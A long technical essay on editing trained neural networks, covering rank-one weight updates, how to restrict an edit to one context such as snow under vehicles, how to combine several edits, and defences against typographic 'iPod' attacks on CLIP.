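# Restricting a model edit to one context and making several edits at once without side effects

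## What an edit to a trained model is, and the two problems it raises

Model editing means changing a trained machine-learning model so that it behaves differently on some inputs and as before on all others. The models are neural networks, which pass an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a table of adjustable weights. Training sets the weights from examples. An edit later changes some of them, often in a single layer, to correct a mistake, update a fact or fit the model to conditions that its training data lacked. Researchers have edited image classifiers, which assign a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes, as well as text classifiers and language models.

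Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021) showed in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* how to use a single doctored photograph to change how an image classifier treats one visual concept. Their post announcing the method on the Gradient Science blog, *Editing a Classifier*, ended with open questions, two of which recur throughout later work on model editing. One was how to "localize" edits so that they "only apply to a specific context", and the other was how to "edit multiple prediction rules at once".

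### Prediction rules, and why retraining is an indirect fix

In the post's running example, most training photographs of cars show them on a road, so a classifier can come to rely on the road as evidence of a car and may then fail on a car driving through snow. A prediction rule is a dependence of this kind, such as treating grass as evidence of a cow or a wheel as evidence of a car. Some rules hold nearly everywhere, while others hold only in the training data. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) still describes classifiers that "can fail catastrophically" because they learned the background along with the object.

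The usual remedy is fine-tuning, which means collecting photographs that show the right behaviour and training the model a little further on them. *Editing a Classifier* objects that such photographs can be hard or expensive to get, and that the process is indirect, because the engineer can specify behaviour only through examples, which is how the unwanted rule arose. Suppose an engineer fine-tunes on a few photographs of buses in snow, each labelled "bus". The error would fall if the weights changed so that the network processed snow like road, took snow as a sign of a bus, or scored "bus" higher for every picture. All three changes fit the labels, and training may produce any mixture of them.

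The objection about the work retraining requires has weakened. Roder and Schweighofer's method needs a person to label patches in only a few hundred images. A secondary network then helps swap backgrounds across the whole training set, and the method works even when every training image fits the false correlation. The objection that retraining is indirect is harder to answer. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) added a meaningless pattern to some of one class's images, which led the network to rely on the pattern. Fine-tuning reduced that reliance only slightly and widened the accuracy gap between images with the pattern and clean ones. This doesn't prove that retraining must fail, since a planted pattern is simpler than a road and background swapping is itself a successful use of retraining on redesigned data. An edit is attractive because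 the engineer can specify which rule to change.

In the 2021 method, the engineer marks the snow in a picture and alters one layer so that the network processes snow as it would road. The same technique made a classifier ignore a handwritten "iPod" label on household objects. In *Editing a Classifier*, such a change should generalise, so that an edit to "wheel" takes effect in every image with a wheel. This can be too broad for snow, because the classifier should still process snow as snow in a photograph of a ski slope.

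### A formal definition

Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, give an exact definition as part of a benchmark in which language models work directly on the weights of small networks. Write θ for the weights of the original model, f_θ for the function it computes and X for the set of all possible inputs. An edit task consists of a set U of inputs within X and a target behaviour h. A solution is a new set of weights θ′ such that

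f_θ′(x) ≈ h(x) for every x in U, and f_θ′(x) ≈ f_θ(x) for every x outside U.

Here ≈ means agreement by the task's standard, such as the same predicted class or a small numerical error. The benchmark also limits which weights may change, or how complex the change may be. In one task, the solver must make a cat-or-dog classifier label pugs as cats without changing any of its other predictions. In this case, U is the set of pug photographs, and h returns "cat" for each one.

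The set U is the scope of the edit. An edit succeeds if the new model gives the target answer on the inputs that the engineer used to make it. It generalises to the extent that f_θ′ also matches h on the rest of U. Locality is the agreement between f_θ′ and f_θ outside U, and any input outside U on which the two differ is a side effect. *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao et al., 2023) uses the same division but calls success on the edited case "reliability". Published success figures may not be comparable, because *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021) defines "edit success" as the average accuracy over the edited input and its equivalent neighbours together, which includes generalisation.

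Different measures of locality can give different results for the same edit. Suppose the original classifier gets 800 of 1,000 photographs outside U right, and an edit makes 40 of those wrong, corrects 40 of the others and changes no other outputs. Accuracy stays at 80 per cent despite these changes. *HoReN* (2026) compares the edited model's outputs with the original model's, regardless of the true labels, so 80 outputs have changed and locality is 92 per cent. *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (2026) counts only the answers that were right before the edit and wrong after it. That is 40 of 800, so locality is 95 per cent. The comparison with the original model follows the definition of locality most closely, but an engineer who cares about harm may reasonably prefer to count broken answers.

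The choice of test inputs matters at least as much. A photograph of a teapot is a poor test of an edit to snow because the two are unrelated. In *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022) therefore test inputs that are just outside the edit's scope but look as if they belong to it. After editing a language model's answer about the class of the ship USS Lawrence, they ask about the class of the USS Sumner. They also test inputs just inside the scope. If the edit sets the answer to "Who is the UK PM?" to Boris Johnson, the model should also change its answer when asked where Johnson is prime minister, even though the correct answer is a country rather than the name the edit supplied. In the medical study, the inputs just outside the scope pair the edited question with a different image, or the edited image with a different question.

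### Choosing one scope, and combining several

The question about context is mainly how to choose U. For the snow edit, a natural target h(x) is the answer the old classifier would give if the snow in photograph x were road. U could then contain every photograph with snow, or only those with snow under a vehicle. The wider choice includes the ski slope, so the definition requires the classifier to ignore some of its best evidence for what that picture shows. A method could achieve perfect success, generalisation and locality by that definition and still make the classifier worse for its owner.

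A single photograph of a van in snow cannot settle the choice, because it belongs to both sets. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that the correct scope "may be unknown or ambiguous", so they train their editor on examples of inputs that an edit should and should not affect. Whoever supplies those examples then decides the scope. Even after someone has chosen U, they still have to find a change to the model that respects the boundary of U.

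Each edit has its own pair, (U₁, h₁), (U₂, h₂) and so on. Mitchell and colleagues define the scope of the whole collection as the union of the separate scopes, whether the engineer applies the edits in a batch or in sequence. The union determines where the model may change, but it doesn't determine what the model should do on an input that lies in two scopes. For example, an image might show a van in the snow with a handwritten "iPod" label on its door. The target answer for the snow edit removes the influence of the snow but keeps that of the label, while the target answer for the label edit removes the influence of the label but keeps that of the snow. The owner wants both influences removed, and neither h₁ nor h₂ describes that.

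Even when the scopes of two edits do not overlap, the later edit can undo the earlier one, because both change the same weights. This damage is called interference, and some scoring methods cannot detect it. *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing* (2026) tests each edit immediately after making it, and measures locality against the model just before that edit. *HoReN* tests all the edits on the final model and measures locality against the original. If each of 100 edits changed a different 0.5 per cent of the outputs outside every scope, each edit would leave 99.5 per cent of those outputs unchanged, but the final model would differ from the original on half of them.

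### A layer as a memory of keys and values

Treating a layer as a memory helps explain why a change meant for one concept reaches others. The vector that enters the layer is a key, k, which the layer multiplies by its weight matrix W to produce a value, v = Wk. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) applied this old idea to networks that generate images. Their keys are the features at a single location in the picture, 512 numbers in one example, and they found that a given key tends to match similar things across many images. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) applied it to a language model. They take the key from a middle layer at the last word of a subject's name, such as "Space Needle", and treat the value as a record of the subject's properties, such as its city. For the snow edit, the key is a vector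 that represents snow at the layer's input, and the new value is a vector that represents road at its output.

If all the keys have length one and are at right angles to one another, the memory returns every stored value exactly. The matrix is then the sum v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …, where each term is a column vector times a row vector. Multiplying this matrix by k₂ gives exactly v₂, because k₂ has length one and its dot product with every other key is zero. An engineer could add another pair without changing the values returned for the old keys, provided the new key was at right angles to all of them.

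Keys of N numbers leave room for only N such directions, and a network that represents more concepts than that must let its keys lean towards one another. No matrix may then return every value exactly. The best available one minimises the total squared error, the sum of ‖vᵢ − Wkᵢ‖² over all the pairs. Put the keys side by side as the columns of a matrix K and the values as the columns of V. Setting the derivative of the error to zero gives

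WC = VKᵀ, where C = KKᵀ.

C is the second-moment matrix of the keys, which measures how strongly ordinary keys point in each direction. Nobody has a list of everything a layer stores, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from the keys that a sample of Wikipedia text produces.

### The update that disturbs other keys least

Now let k∗ be the key to edit and v∗ its new value. The new matrix W′ must satisfy W′k∗ = v∗ exactly and, subject to that, keep the total error on the old pairs as small as possible. This is a least-squares problem with one constraint. A vector Λ of Lagrange multipliers, one for each coordinate of the value, turns it into the condition

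W′C = VKᵀ + Λk∗ᵀ.

Subtracting WC = VKᵀ leaves (W′ − W)C = Λk∗ᵀ. Since C is symmetric, and assuming that it has an inverse, W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ. Multiplying both sides by k∗ and using the constraint gives v∗ = Wk∗ + Λ(k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗), which fixes Λ. The result is

W′ = W + (v∗ − Wk∗)(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗).

The correction is a column vector times a row vector, which is why it is called a rank-one update. The column, v∗ − Wk∗, is the difference between the value the engineer wants and the value the layer now returns. The row determines how much the layer's output changes for each key.

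The formula holds for any W, even though the weights of a trained network were not fitted to this least-squares problem. It follows from choosing the change D = W′ − W to minimise the sum of ‖Dkᵢ‖² over ordinary keys, subject to Dk∗ = v∗ − Wk∗. Bau and colleagues derived the row direction C⁻¹k∗ and searched for the column numerically, because their layers include nonlinear steps after the multiplication. Meng and colleagues gave the closed form for a purely linear layer, and *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) extends it to many keys in one update.

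### How much of an edit another key receives

Any other key k also passes through the new matrix. Its value shifts by

(W′ − W)k = (v∗ − Wk∗) × (kᵀC⁻¹k∗) / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗).

So k receives the same change as k∗, scaled by the fraction on the right, which is the overlap. The overlap equals 1 for the edited key and 0 for a key that the edit leaves alone, and it can also be negative or greater than 1. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, describe it geometrically. After the space is rescaled so that ordinary keys spread equally in all directions, which is called whitening, the overlap is the dot product of the two rescaled keys divided by the squared length of the rescaled edited key.

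A two-dimensional example shows what C does. Let k∗ = (1, 0) and k = (0.6, 0.8), both of length one. If C is the identity matrix I, so that ordinary keys favour no direction, the overlap is the dot product, 0.6, and k receives 60 per cent of an edit meant for k∗. Now suppose that keys like k are common and others are rare, with C = 0.1 I + kkᵀ. The rows of C are then (0.46, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.74), and C⁻¹k∗ is proportional to (0.74, −0.48), which is almost at right angles to k. The overlap falls to (0.6 × 0.74 − 0.8 × 0.48) / 0.74 = 0.06 / 0.74, or about 0.08.

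This protection increases the edit's effect on some other keys. The mirror image of k, the key (0.6, −0.8), is rare under the second C. Its overlap rises from 0.6 with the identity matrix to 0.828 / 0.74, about 1.12, so it receives more of the edit than the edited key does. The update least disturbs the directions that were common in the sample used to compute C, so if that sample had few ski slopes in it, the formula gives them little protection.

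An experiment in *Memory by Design* (2026), a study of memory layers for sequence models, supports the basic geometry. The memory held six associations. Two of their keys had a dot product of 0.98, and the rest were at right angles. After repeated writes at one of the two similar keys, every method recalled the associations with a mean error below 0.0001. After writes at the other key, the methods' errors differed, and the method that tracked the full covariance settled at the lowest error. These layers update their memory as they read, so the result is more relevant to the role of C than to editing a finished model.

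The overlap depends only on the key, which limits how well an edit can be restricted to one context. If snow on a ski slope and snow under a van produce the same key, both have an overlap of 1, and no choice of C can separate them. If the surroundings add a trace c to the key, so that k = k∗ + c, the overlap becomes 1 + (cᵀC⁻¹k∗) / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗). The trace then weakens or strengthens the edit in proportion, with no threshold at which the edit switches off.

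The "least disturbance" guarantee is also narrow, because it covers only the squared change in one layer's output, and only for a change to that one matrix. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) compares the rank-one update with writing a new association into a single spare unit of a language model. Bringing the target word into the model's ten most likely continuations raised the loss on held-out text by 0.0681 nats (a unit of prediction error) with the closed-form rank-one update, and by 0.0016 nats with the spare unit, about a fortieth as much. However, the second method uses up a spare unit for each association, which the rank-one update does not. The paper still concludes that the covariance term is the part of the rank-one method worth keeping.

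After n successive edits, the value of a key k has shifted by the sum of n terms, each the overlap of k with one edited key times the change made in that edit. If k is itself the key of an earlier edit, the terms from later edits are interference, and the earliest edits are the most exposed because the most edits follow them. Hu and colleagues regard this sum as the fundamental reason long sequences of edits ruin a language model. The formula supports this claim for the layer's own output, but later layers can amplify or absorb a shift. How fast the damage grows also depends on whether the terms reinforce or cancel one another.

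They also measured overlaps among 128 subjects in eleven language models. Most were close to zero, and closer still in larger models, but every layer had exceptions. At the first layer of three sizes of GPT-2 and of the larger GPT-J, the overlap between the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky exceeded 0.95, and in GPT-J it reached 1.00. According to them, an edit at that layer that made French one man's native language would also make it the other's. "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1", products of different companies, also had an overlap of 1.00 there.

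## Treating snow as road, and ignoring the word "iPod"

The rank-one update began as a way to change what an image generator draws. Bau and colleagues worked with generative adversarial networks, which turn a list of random numbers into a picture of, say, a church. They wanted to let users change a rule the generator follows, such as ending towers in domes, so that every later picture would follow the new rule. A year later, Santurkar and colleagues adapted the update to classifiers.

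### The ancestor: rewriting an image generator

Bau and colleagues' program lets a user edit a generator in three steps, called Copy, Paste and Context. In one example, the user copies a rider's helmet, pastes it onto a horse's head in another picture, and then marks the heads of several more horses. The pasted features become the new value, and the program computes the direction of the update from the keys at the marked heads. The user therefore controls how far the change spreads by giving examples of where it should apply. The edited generator put hats on horses in many poses, although its training photographs showed no horses in hats. "Context" has a narrower meaning here than it does in localising an edit, because the user can mark places that should change but not similar places that should stay the same.

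On 10,000 generated churches, an edit that replaced domes with spires changed 92 per cent of the dome pixels. The rest of the picture changed by only 0.02 on LPIPS, a measure of perceived difference on which 0 means no change. Fine-tuning all the weights changed 41 per cent of the dome pixels and the rest of the picture by 0.36. An edit that turned domes into trees changed 49 per cent of the dome pixels. The generator had also learned to draw the watermarks of stock photographs, which appeared in the middle of 64 pictures in 1,000 and at the bottom of 26. One rank-one update removed them all. Switching off the 60 units most correlated with the text left four watermarks and began to distort the rest of the picture.

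Bau and colleagues edited a rule about context in a model that generates images of kitchens. The model had learned that bright windows go with bright reflections on tabletops. Using 15 pairs of scenes that differed only in whether the bright windows were present, they found a rank-one change to one layer that reversed this relationship, so that adding windows dimmed the reflections. A change to a single layer can therefore alter how one part of an image depends on another, at least when the network already represents the connection.

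They also applied several edits in succession to one church generator, removing the watermarks, adding crowds and growing trees out of the towers. They published pictures of the result but no measurement of how much each edit disturbed the earlier ones.

### The procedure for a classifier

*Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* starts from a pair of images, which it calls an exemplar. The original image x contains the familiar concept, such as a road. The engineer makes an altered copy x′ in which snow covers the road, and a mask records which pixels changed. Both images then pass through the network as far as the chosen layer. The keys are the features that enter the layer at the masked places in x′, and the values are the features that leave it at the same places in x. The edit is the solution to

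minimise the sum of ‖v∗ᵢⱼ − f(k∗ᵢⱼ; W′)‖ over all (i, j) in S, subject to W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹d)ᵀ.

Here S is the set of masked locations, f is the layer including its nonlinear steps, and d is the direction that best summarises the keys at those locations (their top eigenvector). The program computes C from the keys of the whole test set and searches for Λ numerically. It uses no class labels. Before the nonlinear steps, the edit changes the output for any other key k by Λ(dᵀC⁻¹k), which is the overlap formula with d in place of the edited key. An engineer with several exemplars adds their locations to S.

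Residual networks needed an adjustment because they have skip connections, which carry the input of a block of layers around the block and add it to the output. An edit inside the block would lose much of its effect because the skip connection would still add the unedited features. Santurkar and colleagues therefore edited only the last layer of each block and counted the skip connection as part of that layer.

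### Vehicles on snowy roads

The snow test used VGG16, a network with 13 convolutional layers, trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet photographs. Santurkar and colleagues searched Flickr for seven classes associated with roads, such as school buses, fire trucks and motor scooters, "on snow". They kept about 20 photographs of each class, except traffic lights, for which they kept nine. They edited the last convolutional layer using a single exemplar, an image of a police van in which they had replaced the road by hand with a snow texture. Police vans were not among the seven test classes.

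The edit lowered the error rate consistently across several classes. Fine-tuning on the same exemplar did not help, whether it changed only the edited layer (local fine-tuning) or that layer and all later ones (global fine-tuning). The test set has only about 130 photographs, so the size of the improvement is less certain than the finding that a doctored picture of one vehicle can reduce errors on real pictures of others.

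To check the edit's effect on snow elsewhere, Santurkar and colleagues used a segmentation model, which labels each pixel with what it depicts, to find the 246 of 50,000 ImageNet test images that contain snow. The classifier's accuracy on these images fell from 92.27 per cent (227 correct) to 91.05 per cent (224 correct). They conclude that the edit does not affect the classifier disproportionately.

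This is the paper's only direct measurement of spillover into another context, and it is weaker than it looks. The 246 images include every photograph in which the segmentation model found snow, whether or not the classifier needs the snow to name the object. They were also unusually easy for the network, which gets only 73.7 per cent of all ImageNet test images right, and it can lose some of the evidence in an easy image and still give the same label. Three failures in 246 are compatible with a true failure rate from about 0.3 to 3.5 per cent. Only one test image in 200 contained snow, so C would have given ski slopes little protection.

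The paper warns that if a dataset has classes for which snow is essential, "this might not be an appropriate edit to perform". It leaves that decision to the model's designer, but it also describes a test that could help. The test restyles one concept in existing photographs and measures how much accuracy each class loses, which shows which classes depend on that concept. When Santurkar and colleagues restyled grass, VGG16's accuracy on croquet balls dropped by 25 per cent, while its accuracy on collies did not change. Running the same test on snow before the edit would show which classes depend on snow.

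### The word "iPod" on a teapot

CLIP is an OpenAI model that learned to match photographs with captions. It can classify a photograph without further training by picking the class name whose text representation is closest to the image's. It also learned to read, which makes it vulnerable to typographic attacks. In 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues found that a piece of paper with "iPod" written on it makes CLIP classify a household object as an iPod.

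Santurkar and colleagues reproduced the error with six objects, including a teapot, a mug and a wine bottle. They photographed each object plain, with a blank piece of paper attached, and with the handwritten word "iPod". CLIP correctly classified the objects with blank paper, so the word was causing the errors, not the paper. The edit mapped the text "iPod" to a blank area. As the exemplar, they tried both a photograph of the teapot with its handwritten label and an ImageNet picture of a can opener with the word typed onto it, and each corrected every error.

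Global fine-tuning also corrected most of the errors, but only with carefully chosen settings. The fine-tuned model associated the word "iPod" with "teapot", the class used for fine-tuning, and became much less accurate on ordinary photographs of iPods. The edit left accuracy on ordinary images largely intact. Local fine-tuning corrected only some of the errors.

The success on real iPods does not mean that the edit distinguishes a true label from a false one, because a classifier that ignores the word can still recognise an iPod by its screen and wheel. Ignoring the word would hurt performance in a task where the word is the main evidence, such as telling apart two plain boxes by their labels. The edit's exemplar also contains only one word, and the test does not show whether a label reading "pizza" would still fool the edited model.

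### A benchmark of artificial failures

To test the method on more than two cases, Santurkar and colleagues generated failures automatically. Segmentation models found concepts such as roads, wheels and trees in existing photographs, and a style-transfer network, which repaints an image region in the texture of another image, made them snowy, wooden or covered in graffiti. The tests covered VGG and ResNet classifiers trained on ImageNet or on Places, a collection of photographs of scenes. For each pair of concept and style, a few exemplars came from one randomly chosen class, the target class. The score uses only images that the classifier got right before the transformation:

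errors corrected = (errors before the edit − errors after it) / errors before the edit.

If the transformation causes 40 errors and 28 remain after the edit, the score is 30 per cent. If the edit raises the number of errors to 48, the score is minus 20 per cent. The researchers chose the layer and the other settings on a validation set, and they rejected any setting that lowered overall test accuracy by more than 0.25 per cent.

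With three exemplars, editing and fine-tuning both corrected many errors in the target class. Editing also reduced errors in other classes, often by more than 20 percentage points, and worked on textures absent from the exemplars. Fine-tuning usually caused more errors in other classes than it corrected, and using more exemplars or a looser limit on lost accuracy often made fine-tuning worse on those classes. Without the rank-one restriction, editing was much less effective, which suggests that the restriction keeps the layer from overfitting to the few exemplars.

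Bau and colleagues imposed the new values only within the mask, but Santurkar and colleagues corrected more errors by imposing the constraint on the entire image. They suggest that this preserves the old mapping in the regions without the concept. In a deep layer, it may also help because features outside the mask already carry traces of the nearby snow, and the wider constraint requires the layer to remove those too.

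The benchmark is a weak test of edits that should apply in only one context. The researchers manually excluded any class defined by the transformed concept, such as a dog breed when dogs are restyled. That is sensible for measuring repairs, but it removes the conflicts that make context matter. Ordinary ski slopes count only towards overall accuracy, which may fall by 0.25 percentage points. That is 125 of the 50,000 images, so an edit could make the model misclassify half of the 246 snowy ones and still pass.

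The experiments also don't test the second open question, about making several edits at once, since each rewrites a single concept. Making edits jointly would require changing the method, because all the exemplars of one edit share the direction d, and a rank-one update allows only one such direction. Bau and colleagues' formulation allows higher-rank updates, but their rank-ten edit, which turned domes into spires, still changed only one rule.

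### Why identical keys cannot be separated by context

If snow under a vehicle and snow on a ski slope enter the layer as the same key k, then by the overlap formula a rank-one update changes the layer's output for both in the same way. So does any other change to the layer's weights, including fine-tuning, because the layer computes its output from its input alone. With new weights W′, it returns W′k for both photographs. In a convolutional layer, neighbouring keys also contribute to each output location, so the output can differ where the snow meets a tyre, but the snow's own contribution is the same in both photographs.

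The context must therefore enter somewhere else. Earlier layers may already have mixed the surroundings into the key, so that snow near a van and snow near a skier produce different keys. An edit could also target a later layer, where the features of the snow and the van are combined. Or a gate could take the whole photograph as input and choose between the old and new weights.

Bau and colleagues recommended editing their generator at layers where neighbouring locations have little influence on one another. They rendered patches of features in isolation and compared them with the same patches cut from full pictures. The two matched well enough in layers 6 to 11 of StyleGANv2. Such layers work well as a memory with one entry per concept, but poorly for an edit that should depend on what is next to the concept.

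The classifier tests edited layers whose keys carry more context. VGG16's filter sizes and pooling steps imply that a key entering the last convolutional layer depends on a square of 164 by 164 pixels in a 224 by 224 photograph, so it can reflect a van or a skier beside the snow. For the earliest VGG16 layer in the paper's main experiments, the square is 60 by 60 pixels. Santurkar and colleagues found that edits to deeper layers corrected more errors, and they used the last layer for both the snow test and the "iPod" test. The deduction assumes that the keys are identical, which need not be true in the layers they edited. The loss of only three snowy images would fit keys that differ between roads and slopes.

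But the edit, made on a police van, also worked on other vehicles, so the surroundings cannot have changed the key very much in the direction that the update uses. The similarity that extends the edit from a van to a scooter could also extend it to a ski slope. Comparing the keys for snow under vehicles with those for snow on slopes would settle this without any edit. The paper does not make this comparison, and its study of layers measured corrected errors, not the effect of context, so its choice of layers is compatible with the deduction but does not test it.

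With a rank-one update, adding a second exemplar in which x and x′ are the same photograph of a ski slope would not work well as a way to keep the snow there unchanged. Once d is fixed, so is the ratio between the change on the slope and the change on the road. The optimiser can adjust only Λ, so it would have to weaken the edit everywhere to protect the slope. The engineer would need a different d, almost at right angles (after the rescaling by C⁻¹) to the keys of snow on slopes, and such a direction exists only if those keys differ from the keys of snow on roads.

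### Later defences against misleading text

Typographic attacks remained a problem after the "iPod" edit. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,162 photographs of real attacks across hundreds of object categories. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of such attacks on household robots, reports that the 99 models tested on that collection lost 26 per cent accuracy on average. Later researchers have mostly tried to suppress CLIP's reading in general instead of one word at a time. Context then matters more, because a model that cannot read "iPod" on a teapot may also be unable to read a street sign.

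Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, located the parts of CLIP that process written text in images. They used versions of CLIP that divide an image into patches and use components called attention heads to gather information from the patches into one summary vector, the class token. The researchers added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and ranked the heads by how much of their attention to the image went to the text. They then switched off heads in that order, skipping any that did not help, and stopped before accuracy on ordinary images had fallen by one percentage point. In total, they switched off between 4.5 and 10.1 per cent of the heads. Accuracy on three sets of photographs with handwritten notes rose by 9 to 31 points, depending on the model and the set.

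The defence makes the models worse at reading. On a test of word recognition, the smallest model's score fell from 55.5 to 25.0 per cent and the largest's from 74.8 to 54.5. Hufe and colleagues accept this loss and recommend their models only where the danger of misleading text outweighs the usefulness of reading. One such setting is the diagnosis of skin lesions, where misleading text cut a CLIP model's accuracy on melanoma from 84.1 to 62.1 per cent and the defence brought it back to 81.4. The edit applies to the whole deployment, so the owner chooses its context by deciding where to install the model.

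They also tried a simpler defence, using ordinary text-recognition software to find the text in an image and then blurring it. This was more accurate than their own method on images with artificially added text at every model size (79.6 versus 68.8 per cent in one case), and it changed accuracy on ordinary images by at most 0.3 points. But it has to run on every image, and it removes the text even for tasks that need it.

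In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025), Joseph, Suresh and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. They switched off 495 of the 49,152 features, choosing those that were much more active on images with added text and others that pointed in similar directions. Accuracy rose from 54 to 79 per cent on one set of attacks and by 4 to 6 points on two others, while accuracy on ImageNet fell by 0.7 points. These benchmarks all score naming the object, so they cannot show how much of the model's ability to read survived. The technique helped much less with backgrounds. On a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water, accuracy on the worst-affected group rose only from 22.4 to 24.6 per cent under the stricter of two selection rules. The researchers suggest that diffuse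 features such as backgrounds become entangled with others early in the network, which would make snow harder to remove than a written word.

Large vision-language models often take in the features of every patch, not only the class token. In these models, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, therefore replaced the entire output of the reading heads with zeros, which improved the models' answers to questions about images with misleading text. This blocks one route by which any text, misleading or not, can reach the language model.

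*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026), by the same group, describes a gate that suppresses a reading head only when its contribution to the class token exceeds its average on images without text by a set number of standard deviations. In one version, averaged over five models, permanent suppression had cut accuracy on ordinary images from 81.5 to 80.5 per cent, and the gate brought it back to 81.4. The gate protected less well against attacks, raising accuracy on one attack set from 45.6 to 76.8 per cent, compared with 82.4 for permanent suppression.

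However, the gate responds to text whether or not it is misleading. Hufe and colleagues found that the head that attends most to text in their smallest model was also more active on ordinary photographs with watermarks or copyright tags. A gate that depends on such activity should open as readily for a genuine street sign as for a false label. It therefore avoids side effects on images without text, but does little to protect the model's ability to read.

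Whether a word is misleading often depends on what the user wants to know, and two other approaches take that into account. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) looks for text in the image that is likely to affect the answer to the current question. It replaces that text with two different irrelevant texts and chooses its answer according to whether the answers to the edited images agree. On benchmarks of attacks, this recovered 67.9 to 75.0 per cent of the failures and harmed 0.5 to 1.1 per cent of cases. Questions about the writing itself would be a harder test, because the method begins by replacing the writing.

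*Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes an image encoder that takes a written instruction along with the picture. Depending on the instruction, it represents either the object or the text written on it, so telling it to ignore the text makes it more robust without removing its ability to read. But the engineer has to build instruction-following into the encoder and cannot add it with a small edit to a finished classifier.

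Westerhoff and colleagues found that attaching a larger language model to the vision encoder made the combined system both less vulnerable to typographic attacks and better at understanding text. A model can therefore become more resistant to false labels without losing its ability to read. The edited versions of CLIP lose that ability because the edits remove information about text inside the image encoder, before any later component can use the question to determine whether the word matters.

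## Suppressing a misleading feature only when it misleads

A classifier can learn to recognise horses by the hurdles they jump over. An engineer could correct this by removing the hurdle feature from one layer's activations, but the network may represent hurdles and stripes by similar directions. Removing the hurdle direction from every image's activations would then weaken the evidence that separates zebras from horses. In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) therefore apply the correction only to images that meet a condition.

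They call a misleading feature an artefact, which can be a hurdle, a watermark or a band-aid next to a mole. They distinguish two ways in which correcting for an artefact unconditionally does harm. First, the network may need the same feature elsewhere. Stripes may mislead it about horses but still help it identify zebras, however precisely the engineer isolates them. Second, the direction computed for an artefact such as hurdles may accidentally include other, useful features. A more accurate direction helps only with the second problem, whereas a condition can help with both.

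### Estimating the direction of an artefact

The engineer collects images with and without the artefact and records a layer's activations for both sets. The engineer can then train a linear classifier to separate the sets and use its weights as a concept vector, called a "filter" vector. Another kind of concept vector, the "pattern" vector, is the covariance between the activations and the yes-or-no artefact label, divided by the label's variance. Because the label has only two values, this equals the mean activation with the artefact minus the mean activation without it.

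The two vectors can differ greatly. If both sets of activations have the same covariance Σ, the best separating direction is Σ⁻¹ times the difference between the means, which resembles the row C⁻¹k∗ of the rank-one update. This vector gives more weight to directions in which the images otherwise vary little, even if the artefact moves the activations only slightly along them. It is therefore good for detecting an artefact but can be a poor guide to what should be removed.

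Bareeva and colleagues added artefacts to clean images and measured the cosine similarity between the resulting change in activations and each vector (1 means the same direction, 0 means right angles). For a green box added to pictures of birds, in ResNet18, the pattern vector scored 0.82 and the filter vector 0.10. The pattern vector's score fell to 0.56 when they estimated the vector from ordinary dataset images instead of matched pairs. For band-aids on skin, in EfficientNet-B0, the pattern vector estimated from ordinary images scored −0.08, so it was almost unrelated to the change that a band-aid causes. They used pattern vectors from matched pairs for their corrections, which requires a convincing way to paste the artefact into clean images.

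*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) explains why both sets of images should come from a single class. If band-aids appear mostly next to harmless moles, harmless moles are also more common in the images with band-aids than in the rest. A vector computed across all classes would then mix the concept of a band-aid with that of a harmless mole.

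### Removing one direction or several

Let v be the concept vector scaled to length one, a the activation for an image, and z the mean activation without the artefact. The unconditional correction, which Christopher Anders and colleagues introduced in 2022, is

h(a) = a − vvᵀ(a − z).

The number vᵀ(a − z) is how far the image lies from the clean average along v, and the formula subtracts that distance. Every image then has the same coordinate along v, and its components at right angles to v are unchanged. The subtraction does no harm if clean images never vary along v, which requires every other concept to be at right angles to the artefact.

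If the next step multiplies the activations by a matrix W, the correction changes the result by −Wv × vᵀ(a − z). This has the same column-times-row form as the rank-one update, but vᵀ replaces (C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ, so the formula gives no special protection to directions that are common in ordinary images.

For several artefacts, put their concept vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix V, and let z be the mean over images with none of them. The corrected activation p should be as close as possible to a, subject to Vᵀ(p − z) = 0. Lagrange multipliers give p = a − Vλ. Substituting this into the constraint gives λ = (VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ(a − z), so

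h(a) = a − V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ(a − z).

The joint formula projects out the whole subspace that the concept vectors span. Removing the vectors one at a time gives the same result only if they are orthogonal. Suppose z = 0, v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and a = (0, 1). Removing v₁ changes nothing, since a has no component along it. Removing v₂ then gives (−0.48, 0.36), which does have a component along v₁, so the second removal undoes the first. The joint formula prevents this interference, but here it returns (0, 0), erasing the whole activation. In general, projecting out k independent concept vectors removes k dimensions from the layer's activation space.

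### Choosing the condition

In the conditional version, a function r takes the image x and returns the set of artefacts to remove. The network first processes the image without any correction. If r(x) is empty, the network keeps its original output. Otherwise, the later layers run again on activations corrected for only the artefacts in r(x). When an image falls within the scopes of two edits, such as the van in the snow with an "iPod" label on its door, r returns both artefacts if both should be removed, and the joint formula corrects for them together.

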